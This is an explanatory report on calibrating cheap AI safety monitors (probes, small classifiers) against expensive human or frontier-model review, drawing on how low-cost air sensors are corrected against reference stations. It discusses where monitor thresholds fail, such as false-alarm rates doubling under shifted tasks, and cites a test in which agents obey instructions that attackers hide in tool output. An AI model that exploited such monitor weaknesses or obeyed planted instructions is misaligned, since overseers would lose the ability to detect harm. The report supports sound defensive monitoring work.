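# Calibrating Cheap AI Monitors Against Expensive Review, with Lessons from Low-Cost Air Sensor Networks

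## What is a cheap monitor, and why does it need an expensive one?

An AI monitor is a program that reads the exchanges between an AI system and its users and scores each one for how likely it is to be harmful. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use monitors to catch requests for help with weapons or hacking and to detect users in distress. Some monitors also check whether the AI system is departing from its instructions. Trained people and the largest language models, known as frontier models, are the best judges of these exchanges, but both cost too much to review them all. So a small, cheap monitor reads nearly all of the traffic but makes many mistakes, and an expensive reviewer reads a small share of it. Engineers then calibrate the monitor by using the reviewer's verdicts to correct its scores.

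People who measure air pollution have a similar problem. They have a few accurate stations and a growing number of cheap sensors with known faults, and they have developed practices for correcting the sensors against the stations. It is an open question how much of this applies to AI monitors, since the two fields grew separately.

### Sensors and stations

Fine particle pollution, or PM2.5, is reported as the mass of airborne particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, in micrograms per cubic metre of air. A low-cost sensor estimates this mass from scattered light instead of weighing the particles. In the usual design, described in *A Survey on Sensor Calibration in Air Pollution Monitoring Deployments* (Maag, Zhou and Thiele, 2018), air passes through a small chamber where an LED or a weak laser lights it, and a photodiode measures how strongly the particles scatter the light. In an early model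 from PurpleAir, a company that sells sensors to households, the laser counts particles at six sizes and an algorithm converts the counts into a mass, according to AQMD, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area.

A reference station measures particle pollution more directly. In the classic method, a pump draws air through a filter for a day and a laboratory weighs what the filter has caught. Hammad (2024), in *Examining the State of Air Quality Monitoring Technology*, explained to a Senate committee that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines such a procedure in regulation as a "federal reference method" and approves other instruments as equivalent to it. EPA's *Frequent Questions About Air Sensors* describes both classes of instrument as the gold standard.

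GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in *Air Quality Sensors* (2024) that a sensor typically costs $100 to $5,000 to buy and a reference instrument $15,000 to $40,000. At the bottom of both ranges, one reference instrument costs as much as 150 sensors. The reference instrument usually also needs a climate-controlled shelter, mains power and visits from a technician, while some sensors run on a small solar panel.

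Hammad counts five regulatory stations in Washington, DC, four of which measure PM2.5, and more than three dozen PurpleAir sensors. Denver runs low-cost sensors at 33 schools, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The extra sensors are useful because pollution on a major street can change within tens of metres and within minutes, according to Maag and colleagues, and Washington's four PM2.5 stations cannot track those changes. PurpleAir's network had over 22,000 sensors in about 100 countries by 2023, according to *An overview of outdoor low-cost gas-phase air quality sensor deployments* (Okorn and Iraci, 2024).

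The owner of a cheap sensor often cannot tell from the sensor alone that it is wrong. PurpleAir's devices carry two laser channels, and the company treats a reading as reliable when the two agree, but agreement cannot reveal a fault that both lasers share. Okorn and Iraci note that several agencies have found raw PurpleAir readings up to twice as high as those of reference instruments. EPA warns that heat, cold and humidity can all distort readings, and in one field test cited by Maag and colleagues, only 17 of 38 sensors correlated well with their references. EPA said in 2020 that regulators should not rely on sensor data unless the instrument meets all the regulatory requirements. A sensor can show where to look, but finding that a city's air breaks the law still requires a regulatory station.

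### Monitors and reviewers

The cheapest AI monitor is the *probe*. As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into long lists of numbers, its *activations*, one list at each layer of the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. For the simplest version, the linear probe, engineers start from examples that already carry a label, harmful or harmless, and fit one weight to each number in the list. The score is then

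score = σ(b + (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, n is the number of tokens, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: weigh the activations at each token, add them up, average over the text, and read off a score.

The model already computes its activations to answer, so the probe adds almost no cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They put the cost at less than one ten-thousandth that of using a language model for the same job.

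A small text classifier works from the words instead of the activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made such classifiers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by fine-tuning small language models on synthetic exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers use little compute only by comparison with a large model. Anthropic's previous generation added 23% to the compute used by the service they protected, which is a lot for a filter that rarely finds anything.

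A small model judge needs no training. An engineer writes a prompt that asks an off-the-shelf model whether an exchange is harmful, and the program reads the answer. But a small model can miss many more attacks than a larger one. Kramár and colleagues gave the same prompt to several Google models. The smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, missed 55% of the attacks the team had placed in very long inputs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%.

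People and frontier models do the expensive review. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 of the chatbot's responses to users in serious mental health situations. This took a great deal of professional time but covered only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's traffic.

Frontier models can review large volumes of agent activity. OpenAI has used GPT-5.4 to check the coding agents its staff work with, and in about five months the model reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers, SecurityBrief New Zealand and AI News reported. OpenAI could pay for this on internal work, but Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction on a public service with a comparably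 capable model could double the cost of the service.

Cheap and expensive are relative terms. GPT-5.4 was cheap compared with the security staff who handled those thousand alerts, but it is very expensive compared with a probe. Calibration depends on having one judge that covers nearly everything and another that covers little but that there is good reason to trust more.

### A million interactions

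A monitor gives each item a score and flags those that score at or above a *threshold*, which somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags.

Developers choose thresholds in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues set several of theirs so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Kramár and colleagues searched for the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of errors, and gave false flags on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. False flags get the heavier weight because there is so much ordinary traffic, which means that the *base rate*, the share of all items that are harmful, is low.

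Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 interactions are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. This rate is realistic for some harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Suppose also that the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
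| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 flags, 90 are right. That is 0.9%, or about one in 112. The share of flags that are right is the monitor's *precision*, and in general

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

A monitor that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones is good, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half of the flags to be right, with recall unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

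The 90% and 1% figures are fair. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for closer study caught 91% of short cyberattack requests and flagged 0.7% of short harmless ones from everyday coding traffic. A full production system can do much better on false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues report that theirs, which combines a probe with a text classifier and checks suspicious exchanges twice, flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million.

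The monitor in the example is still useful. At five minutes an item, a person would need about 83,000 hours to review all million items, but only about 840 to review the flagged ones. Harm is also about 89 times more common among the flagged items than in the traffic as a whole. But the flags need review before the company acts on them. If it suspended every flagged user, more than 99 in 100 suspensions would hit someone who had done nothing wrong.

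The table assumes that 100 interactions are harmful, but in practice nobody knows that number. The company sees only the 10,089 flags, and a reviewer has to read some of them to estimate how many are right. To estimate recall, somebody also has to find out what the monitor missed, and the ten misses are among 989,911 unflagged items, about one in every 99,000. Both figures therefore depend on expensive review, and recall is much harder to measure.

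One common measure is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but it doesn't measure how many flags will be false, because it doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate. The monitor in the example must have an AUROC of at least 0.89, yet 99 in 100 of its flags are false.

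### Calibration and drift

In the air sensor literature, calibration means finding how a cheap instrument's output relates to the reference and using that relation to correct the output. If a sensor consistently reads double, halving its readings calibrates it. To calibrate an AI monitor, a developer compares its scores with a reviewer's verdicts, fits a correction or picks a threshold, and checks the result on fresh items. In this report, "calibration" without a qualifier has this meaning.

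Machine learning researchers often use "calibration" in a narrower sense, *probability calibration*, which means that, for example, 70% of the items a monitor gives a 70% chance of harm turn out to be harmful. This property alone doesn't make a monitor useful. If 0.01% of interactions are harmful, a monitor that gave every interaction a 0.01% chance of harm would have perfect probability calibration but would never find anything. Conversely, a monitor's percentages can be far off without affecting the choice of which items to review, as long as it ranks every harmful item above every harmless one.

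*Drift* is a change over time in the relation between an instrument's output and the truth. A sensor has drifted if it shows higher numbers for the same air, but not if its numbers rise because a forest is burning nearby. Maag and colleagues list drift among the most common sources of error in low-cost sensors and attribute it to ageing and impurities. The laser units inside PurpleAir's devices last about two years. A probe can drift without physical wear because it depends on the activations of one particular model. When the developer retrains that model, the activations change, but the probe still applies its old weights to them.

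### The parts side by side

| Air sensor network | AI monitoring | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost sensor | Cheap monitor | The output follows the truth closely enough to be worth correcting |
| Reference station | Expensive reviewer, a person or a frontier model | The reference is much nearer the truth than the cheap instrument |
| Co-location: a sensor runs beside a station, so that both measure the same air | Double scoring: monitor and reviewer judge the same interactions | A correction from these shared cases also holds elsewhere |
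| Weather, such as humidity | Type of traffic, such as very long prompts | Conditions that one can observe explain part of the error |
| Ageing of the sensor | Updates to the model | The relation changes in a way that repeated checks can catch |

The table is a hypothesis. Each row holds only if evidence from both fields supports the assumption in its last column. There are obvious reasons for doubt. For example, unlike smoke, some users try to avoid detection. The match between station and reviewer looks weakest, because a filter's weight doesn't depend on who weighs it, whereas the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

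## How is a cheap instrument calibrated against an expensive one?

Calibration starts by assuming the reference is correct, although no filter or reviewer is completely accurate. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the effort goes into collecting reliable pairs of readings and checking the result on pairs not used in the fit.

### Pairing and cleaning the readings

The correction for PurpleAir sensors across the United States is an example of the whole procedure. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data*, first looked for public sensors mapped within 50 metres of a regulatory station. Owners enter the locations themselves, and these can be wrong because some owners move without updating them, bring the sensor indoors for a while, or give a false address for privacy. The team therefore kept a public sensor only when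 the local air agency confirmed that it stood at the station. With the sensors that EPA sent out and others that agencies already ran, they had 53 sensors at 39 sites in 16 states.

*Performance Testing Protocols, Metrics, and Target Values for Fine Particulate Matter* (Duvall, Clements and colleagues, 2021) is EPA's test protocol for such sensors. It places the sensor's air inlet within 20 metres of the reference's horizontally and within one metre vertically. It also includes a warning about timestamps. One instrument may stamp 07:00 on the average for the hour before and another on the average for the hour after, so matching them by timestamp alone would put every pair an hour out.

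The two instruments also produce values at different rates. A PurpleAir sensor gives one every two minutes and a filter gives one a day, so the engineer has to average both over a common interval. Gäbel and Hertig (2026), in *Recalibration of low-cost O3 and PM2.5 sensors*, ran two sensor boxes beside a station in Augsburg, Germany, for a year and fitted their corrections to hourly means. Barkjohn and colleagues used daily means because they wanted to include filters and because continuous reference instruments of different types agree better over a day than over an hour. Averages with large gaps can mislead, so they used only days on which the sensor had delivered at least 90% of its readings. EPA's protocol sets this minimum at 75%.

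The next step is to clean the data. Some faults are obvious, such as humidity readings of 255% or a temperature of two billion degrees. To find the others, Barkjohn and colleagues compared the two laser channels inside each device and dropped any day when the channels differed by more than 5 micrograms per cubic metre and by more than 61%. Either test alone would have thrown out good data, because a trivial difference can be a large percentage in clean air, and 5 micrograms is a small percentage in smoke. The rule removed 2.1% of the days, and the team also dropped three sensors whose channels still disagreed badly.

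A simpler rule, rejecting any sensor whose two channels correlated poorly over the whole period, would have discarded sound instruments. Ten of the 53 sensors would have failed it, but six of those had low correlations only because of a few wild readings. Removing at most 4% of the days from each of the six raised its correlation from below 0.7 to 0.98 or higher.

The data also came disproportionately from Iowa, which supplied 55% of the pairs, so a formula fitted to all of them would have described mostly Iowa's air. The team reduced the number of Iowa pairs to match California's, the next largest group, but kept all of Iowa's most polluted days because those are rare and matter most for health. That left roughly 12,000 pairs.

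### Why humidity enters the formula

A PurpleAir sensor measures the light that particles scatter. Some particles, especially those rich in sulphate or nitrate, take up water from humid air, swell and scatter more light. Optical reference instruments control for this with a dryer or a humidity regulator, but the PurpleAir has only the slight warmth of its own electronics to dry the air, so it counts some of the water as pollution. Barkjohn and colleagues found that the sensors' overestimate grew as relative humidity rose from 30% to 80%.

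They tried more than a dozen formulas and compared them by *RMSE* (root mean square error), the square root of the average squared error, which weighs large errors more than small ones. A straight line with no weather term had an RMSE of 2.88 micrograms per cubic metre. Adding temperature lowered it only to 2.84, while adding humidity lowered it to 2.52.

Earlier researchers had often corrected for humidity with a curve that climbs steeply as the air nears saturation, as water uptake does. This curve is more physically realistic than the humidity term in the final formula, but it did worse on the national data. Its RMSE was 2.86, hardly better than leaving humidity out. The team suspects that particles vary across the country in ways that water uptake alone doesn't capture. The humidity term in the final formula is therefore based partly on physics and partly on patterns in the data from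 39 American sites.

The sensor's humidity reading is also wrong, because its hygrometer sits inside the warm casing and reads 10% to 24% drier than the air outside. A steady error does no harm, because the team fitted the formula to those same readings. But anyone who applies the formula has to use the device's humidity reading rather than one from a weather report.

### Testing on dates and places left out

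Extra terms nearly always improve a model's fit to the data used to fit it. With 16 coefficients, for humidity, temperature, dew point and their combinations, the RMSE fell to 2.42. Barkjohn and colleagues tested whether such gains held on new data in two ways. They divided the record into 30 periods of about four weeks, fitted the models on 27 and tested them on the other three. They also fitted the models on 15 states and tested them on the sixteenth, repeating this for each state. A random split of days would have overstated the models' accuracy, since two neighbouring days at one station give nearly the same measurement.

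The straight-line fit removed the average bias, which had been 4.2 micrograms per cubic metre on the held-out dates and 2.8 in the held-out states. Adding a humidity term cut the average size of the errors by a further 0.3 to 0.4. The team chose this short formula because longer ones did not improve RMSE or bias in the held-out states, and their coefficients varied widely depending on which state was left out.

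A calibration model normally fits its training data better than new data. Gäbel and Hertig fitted four kinds of model to five months of PM2.5 data, from plain regression to machine learning methods that combine many decision trees. The corrected hourly values accounted for 93% to 97% of the variation in the reference measurements during those months, and for 84% to 93% in the following seven. Only the second range indicates how the sensors will perform in use, and it may still overstate their performance because the sensor boxes never left the reference station.

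### One reading through the formula

The correction is

PM2.5 = 0.524 × PA − 0.0862 × RH + 5.75

where PA is the average of the two channels in micrograms per cubic metre and RH is the relative humidity in percent, both as the device reports them. Suppose the sensor shows 40 at a humidity of 60%. Then 0.524 × 40 is 20.96, and 0.0862 × 60 is 5.17, so the corrected value is 20.96 − 5.17 + 5.75, or about 21.5. The same raw 40 becomes 24.1 in dry air at 30% humidity and 19.8 in damp air at 80%.

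Correction reduced the RMSE over the whole dataset from 8 to 3, at an average concentration of 9. That error is still large for a scientist who wants the exact concentration, but it is usually small enough for telling people whether to stay indoors. EPA sorts daily air quality into categories such as "good" and "moderate", and the corrected readings fell in the right category on 91% of days, even when the formula came from other states' data. EPA's public fire and smoke map uses the correction.

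The formula is less dependable at the ends of its range. At 80% humidity, it converts a raw reading of zero to −1.1, which is impossible but harmless. At the high end, the problem is a lack of data, because a calibration is only a guess outside the conditions its pairs came from. The highest daily average in the data was 109, and fewer than 4% of the days exceeded 20. *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke* reports that the raw readings may stop rising in proportion above 300, and extends the correction with pairs from the summer of 2020.

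One formula can calibrate thousands of PurpleAir sensors only because the units closely resemble one another. Barkjohn and colleagues say the approach would fail for a sensor model whose units differ. AI monitors avoid this problem because every copy of a probe is identical. A calibration for one copy therefore holds for all of them, provided they read the same AI model and the same kind of traffic.

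### What a measured error permits

Duvall and colleagues set targets for deciding what a PM2.5 sensor is good for once its error is known. The tester runs at least three identical sensors beside a reference instrument for 30 days or more, at two sites in different climate regions. If possible, the test includes at least one day at 25 micrograms per cubic meter or above. The tester then fits a straight line to the daily pairs of readings, with the reference on the horizontal axis.

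| Measure | What it describes | EPA target |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the line | Whether the sensor reads too high or too low in proportion | 0.65 to 1.35 |
| Intercept | What the line gives for perfectly clean air | −5 to 5 µg/m³ |
| R² | Share of the variation that the line accounts for | At least 0.70 |
| RMSE | Typical size of the error | At most 7 µg/m³, or 30% of the average concentration |
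| Spread | Disagreement among identical sensors | At most 5 µg/m³, or 30% of the average reading |

These limits are loose, and EPA based them largely on what sensors on the market already achieved. In the field evaluations it reviewed, the RMSE ranged from 2.4 to 7.6 with a median of 5.5, so a limit of 7 excludes only the worst sensors. The limits for ozone sensors are tighter. Duvall's *Highlights on U.S. EPA Efforts on Developing Performance Testing Protocols and Targets* lists a slope within 0.2 of 1 and an R² of at least 0.80.

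The targets apply to one broad group of uses, which includes education, finding pollution hot spots and studying trends. A sensor that meets them gets no certificate and, according to EPA's *Air Sensor Performance Targets and Testing Protocols*, still cannot replace a regulatory instrument.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) instead sorts sensors into classes suited to different uses. Under its particle sensor specification, *Air quality* (2024), a Class 1 sensor is accurate enough for what EU law calls indicative measurements, which may supplement the official stations. Class 2 sensors meet the looser standard for "objective estimation", the least demanding kind of assessment the law recognises. Class 3 sensors meet a still looser standard and have no legal role, but Gäbel and Hertig mention citizen science and teaching as suitable uses. Gäbel and Hertig's own PM2.5 sensors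 could reach Class 1 accuracy once calibrated, though the researchers recommend monthly recalibration to maintain it.

The class depends on the sensor's uncertainty at one particular concentration, the legal limit, which for daily PM2.5 is 30 micrograms in the CEN scheme. In the form that Gäbel and Hertig use,

uncertainty in % = 100 × 2 × √(scatter² − u² + bias²) / reading

where scatter is the typical distance of the readings from the fitted line, u is the reference instrument's own uncertainty, and bias is how far the line itself is off at that concentration. The factor of 2 widens the result to cover about 95% of cases. Take a sensor with a scatter of 3 and a bias of 2 that reads 32 when the truth is 30, and leave u out. The uncertainty is then 2 × √13 / 32, or about 23%.

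CEN judges a sensor by its error at the concentration where an official has to decide whether the air meets the legal limit. A sensor could be accurate on average because of hundreds of clean days and still be useless at a concentration of 30. The specification also warns that a class does not guarantee a sensor's performance in another place, in another climate or at a later date. The classes may change, since the EU adopted stricter air quality limits in 2024.

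### Scoring the same items twice

For an AI monitor, co-location means that the monitor and the reviewer judge the same interactions. This is simpler than co-locating air sensors in some ways, because both can read exactly the same text and nobody has to measure distances or align clocks. But an air sensor bolted to a station provides a new pair of readings every hour at almost no cost, while each new pair for a monitor requires another review. The reviewer also usually answers yes or no. A yes contains much less information than a reading of 21.5 micrograms, and the fit usually produces a threshold or a probability instead of a corrected quantity.

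The developer uses one group of items to train the monitor, another to set the threshold and a third to test the result. All items from the same user, task or family of similar attacks must go into the same group. Otherwise the test contains near copies of items used to train the monitor or set its threshold. Keeping related items together corresponds to leaving out a whole state when testing an air sensor calibration.

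Published datasets don't always keep test data separate from training data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined a public collection of requests that researchers use to predict whether a small language model will refuse to answer. Of the 969 requests in its test set, 207 also appeared in the training set. Leaving out the overlap only lowered the monitor's recall at its strictest threshold from 72% to 71%, but the effect couldn't have been known without checking.

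The developer needs only the harmless items to set the threshold, because the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. Suppose there are 5,000 harmless items and the target rate is 1%. The developer sorts their scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the fiftieth score, so that the monitor flags 50 of them.

Those 5,000 are a sample, and another sample would have put the threshold somewhere else. The standard error of the false-positive rate is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 5,000), or 0.14 percentage points. Two standard errors either side cover roughly 95% of cases, so the true rate probably lies between 0.7% and 1.3%. In a million interactions, this is the difference between 7,000 and 13,000 false flags, which affects how many reviewers a company needs.

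Stricter targets need far more data. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 0.1% with several of their thresholds. With 5,000 harmless items, such a threshold depends on the five highest scores, and the true rate could be from 0.03% to 0.2%. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 400,000 harmless items.

Harmless items are easy to collect. If one interaction in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 5,000 contains 0.5 harmful items on average, so a developer can treat ordinary traffic as harmless without reading it. This stops working when harm is common, or when the target rate is so low that real attacks make up a substantial share of what the monitor flags.

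To measure recall, the developer runs the monitor, with its threshold fixed, on held-out harmful interactions and counts how many it flags. If it flags 90 of 100, recall is 90%, give or take about 6 percentage points. Finding those 100 by reading random traffic would take about a million reviews, so developers often write attacks themselves or have a language model generate them. The measured recall then applies to attacks of that kind, and real attackers may use others.

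### Thresholds with a safety margin

Setting the threshold at the fiftieth score out of 5,000 gives a target false-positive rate of 1%, so the true rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below it. A company that has promised to stay below 1% needs a lower target. Gao sets one with a long-established statistical rule that requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

In the simplest case, the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among the harmless items in the sample and flags only what scores above it. If the target is to flag at most 5% of harmless traffic, this threshold is too low only when every sampled item falls outside the highest-scoring 5%. With m independent items, the chance of that is 0.95^m, which is 5.1% for 58 items and 4.8% for 59. To be 95% confident of meeting the 5% limit, the developer therefore needs at least 59 harmless items. By the same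 reasoning, a 1% limit needs 299 and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995.

Those are minimums, and the threshold they give is so strict that the monitor may catch very little. With more items, the developer can use a score further down the list. Given 5,000 harmless items and a limit of 1%, the rule allows the thirty-ninth highest score rather than the fiftieth, because the developer must be 95% sure of staying within the limit. The monitor will then flag a little under 0.8% of harmless traffic on average.

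The items also have to be independent. Ten attempts at the same task provide closer to one item's worth of information than ten, just as ten readings from one afternoon provide little information about a year of weather.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A threshold is enough for deciding what to flag, but developers want probabilities when combining several monitors or weighing a likely minor harm against an unlikely grave one. A raw score of 0.9 from a probe doesn't mean a 90% chance of harm. Three standard methods convert scores into probabilities, each by fitting a curve to items that a reviewer has judged.

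*Platt scaling*, named after the computer scientist John Platt, is the closest relative of the PurpleAir correction. It fits a slope and an intercept and passes the result through the S-shaped function σ that probes also use:

probability = σ(A × score + B)

The developer chooses the A and B that make the reviewer's actual verdicts most likely. If A is 1.2 and B is −5, a score of 3 becomes σ(−1.4), or 20%. A modest set of verdicts is enough to fit two numbers, but the true relation may not have this shape. The developer could also add a term for an observable condition such as prompt length, as Barkjohn and colleagues did for humidity.

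*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. For example, six items sorted by score might have the verdicts 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 is harmful and 0 is harmless. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both their average, producing 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. It keeps merging until no value is lower than the one before it. The result is a step function that can follow any rising curve. The method needs more verdicts than Platt scaling, and with few of them it fits noise. In this example, it gives the top two items a probability of 1, which two verdicts are too few to support.

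*Temperature scaling* adjusts a single number, T, and suits overconfident neural networks. It divides the network's raw output z by T before converting it to a probability, so σ(z) becomes σ(z / T). If z is 4, setting T to 2 lowers the probability from 98% to 88%. Values of T above 1 move probabilities toward 50%, and values below 1 move them away from it. An item at exactly 50% stays there whatever T is, so temperature scaling cannot correct a monitor that rates everything too high.

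Monitors commonly overestimate the probability of harm for every item, because developers often calibrate them on sets in which half the items are harmful. Suppose a monitor correctly gives an item in such a set a 99% probability of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. In traffic where one interaction in 10,000 is harmful, the odds for the same item shrink by a factor of 9,999, to about 0.0099 to 1, which is a probability of about 1%. The developer can make this adjustment by formula if harmful items look the same in the calibration set as in the traffic, harmless items do too, and there is a reasonable estimate of the base rate.

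### Ranking, probabilities and alarm rates

Ranking cases well, giving calibrated probabilities and meeting a target false-positive rate are separate properties, and a monitor can have any of them without the others.

Duvall and colleagues give the example of an air sensor with an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 5, which tracks the reference almost perfectly but reads about five times too high. It would rank the days of the year in nearly the right order, but every concentration would be wrong. Similarly, a monitor may have a high AUROC but inflated probabilities. Platt scaling can correct the probabilities, but it doesn't change the order of the items as long as the slope A is positive. If the threshold is rescaled with the scores, the monitor flags exactly the same interactions as before.

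Good probabilities don't guarantee a usable alarm rate either. For example, a monitor might give 100 items a 50% chance of harm, of which 50 are harmful, and another 900 items a 0% chance, of which none are harmful. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.97. But if the developer flags everything at 50% or above, the monitor flags 50 of the 950 harmless items, a false-positive rate of 5.3%. If the developer raises the threshold, the monitor flags nothing, so no threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Isotonic regression can cause this problem because it fits a step function, which gives many items the same score.

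A program that flags one item in a hundred at random, meanwhile, meets a 1% false-positive target exactly. Its recall is also 1%.

If the base rate of attacks rises tenfold but the attacks otherwise look the same, the ranking, recall and false-positive rate stay the same, but every probability the monitor gives becomes too low. If harmless users start asking about chemistry homework, the false-positive rate may jump even though the attacks haven't changed. A developer who checks only one of these measures can miss a failure in another.

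### What happens to thresholds fixed in advance

Gao, who works at Alibaba Cloud, tested how monitors perform when a developer fixes the threshold beforehand. For each of four tasks, Gao used the rule with the safety margin to set thresholds for false-positive limits of 5% and 10%, then applied them unchanged to test data. The monitors in the table combine a probe with features of the visible text.

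| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Harmless units for setting the threshold | At the 5% limit: false positives / recall | At the 10% limit: false positives / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.96 | 69 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.93 | 372 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.80 | 100 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
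| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.87 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

The first two monitors kept within their limits, and the first stayed far below them. With only 69 harmless items, the rule for the 5% limit allowed only the highest score as a threshold, and the monitor then raised less than a seventh of the false alarms the limit allowed. More harmless items might have improved recall somewhat, but they would have done little for the refusal monitor at 5%. Even without the safety margin, the probe alone would have reached a recall of only 75%, because too many harmful items scored no higher than the top few percent of harmless ones.

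The third task is the closest to real monitoring of AI agents. It uses AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent works with tools such as a chat program while an attacker hides instructions in the tools' output. The monitor scores the first step the agent takes after reading the planted text, to predict whether the agent will carry out the attacker's goal. The agent tries each case ten times, and Gao counts a false alarm against a case if the monitor flags any of the harmless attempts.

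At the 10% limit, the text-based monitor, the probe and the combination of the two each raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of 75 cases, or 18.7% to 20.0%. The rule for setting the threshold was supposed to keep the rate below 9%, with 95% confidence. The excess is unlikely to be bad luck, because Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of 14 or more false alarms. The two sets contained different user tasks, as they should, and the tasks apparently differed enough to shift the scores. The rule's statistical guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

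At the 5% limit, the same three monitors raised false alarms on at most two of the 75 cases, but they also caught at most two of the 38 harmful ones. Another version of the probe, which averages activations over the whole request, caught none of the 38 despite an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts. A harmful item that scores higher than 92% of the harmless ones raises the AUROC but is still below a threshold that only the top 5% reach.

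The samples are small. With 14 false alarms in 75, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate is 11% to 29%, and Gao had decided beforehand that fewer than 40 harmful cases would be too few for a firm verdict. The test covered only one agent model and one type of attack. The result shows that a threshold can miss its target by a factor of two even with careful handling, but not how often that happens.

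An overall false-alarm rate can also hide differences between groups of tasks. At the 5% limit, both of the text-based monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall. One could apply the limit to each group separately, but each would then need enough harmless cases of its own, and several had too few.

A developer who sets a monitor's threshold on single steps but sends whole tasks to review may get a false alarm rate several times higher than expected. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of harmless steps and an agent takes ten steps per task. If the errors are independent, about 40% of harmless tasks will contain at least one false alarm. The figure stays at 5% if the errors always occur together, and reaches 50% in the worst case, where no task contains more than one. Gao avoided this problem by setting the threshold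 on whole cases.

Training a monitor for the false-positive rates at which it will be used may help. In an exploratory run on the refusal data, Gao trained one to do well at false-positive rates below 10% instead of at all rates. Its recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms, but its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. Choosing by AUROC would therefore have selected the monitor that did worse at that limit. A similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

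Like CEN, Gao makes the permitted uses of an instrument depend on what has been measured about it. The lowest of Gao's three levels requires only that the probe rank unseen items well. The middle level also requires the probe to add something to a good monitor that reads only the text. The highest level, at which the probe may be called a working alarm, requires a threshold from independent data, a realised false-positive rate within the limit, enough harmful test cases and recall of at least 80%. None of the four monitors reached it. Gao's levels are one researcher's proposal, whereas CEN's classes come from a committee of national standards bodies.

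The procedure set no threshold for the web agent's monitor because it had only 23 independent harmless units, and even a 10% limit needs 29. There was therefore no threshold to test, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao declined to report this as a false-positive rate of zero.

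## How should a limited number of expensive reviews be spent?

A sensor mounted beside a reference station produces a new pair of readings every hour, but an AI developer pays for each review separately and has to choose which items to send. Developers use reviews mainly to settle individual cases, such as whether to block an exchange or suspend an account, and to measure how well the monitor works. The most suspicious items are the ones to review for settling cases, but measuring the monitor requires a random sample that includes items nobody suspects, because reviewing only suspicious items won't show how much harm the monitor misses.

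### Passing suspicious items up a cascade

In a *cascade*, a cheap monitor reads everything and passes only suspicious items to a more expensive reviewer. Compared with sending every item to the reviewer, the cost is

relative cost = c + p

where c is the monitor's price per item divided by the reviewer's, and p is the share of items that the monitor passes up. A monitor that costs a hundredth as much as the reviewer and passes up 5% of items brings the cost down to 6%. At that point an even cheaper monitor would save almost nothing, but a more selective one could still save a lot.

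Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades at Anthropic. In the first, the screening classifier used about a third as much compute as the main classifier and sent about 10% of exchanges to it. The formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, of which screening accounts for 77%, matching the share the team reports. For the production system, the team replaced the screening classifier with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier, and total compute fell to about an eighth of the first cascade's. That was about a fortieth of the compute a single, older classifier had needed to check all traffic, though part of that saving came from a newer and more efficient main classifier.

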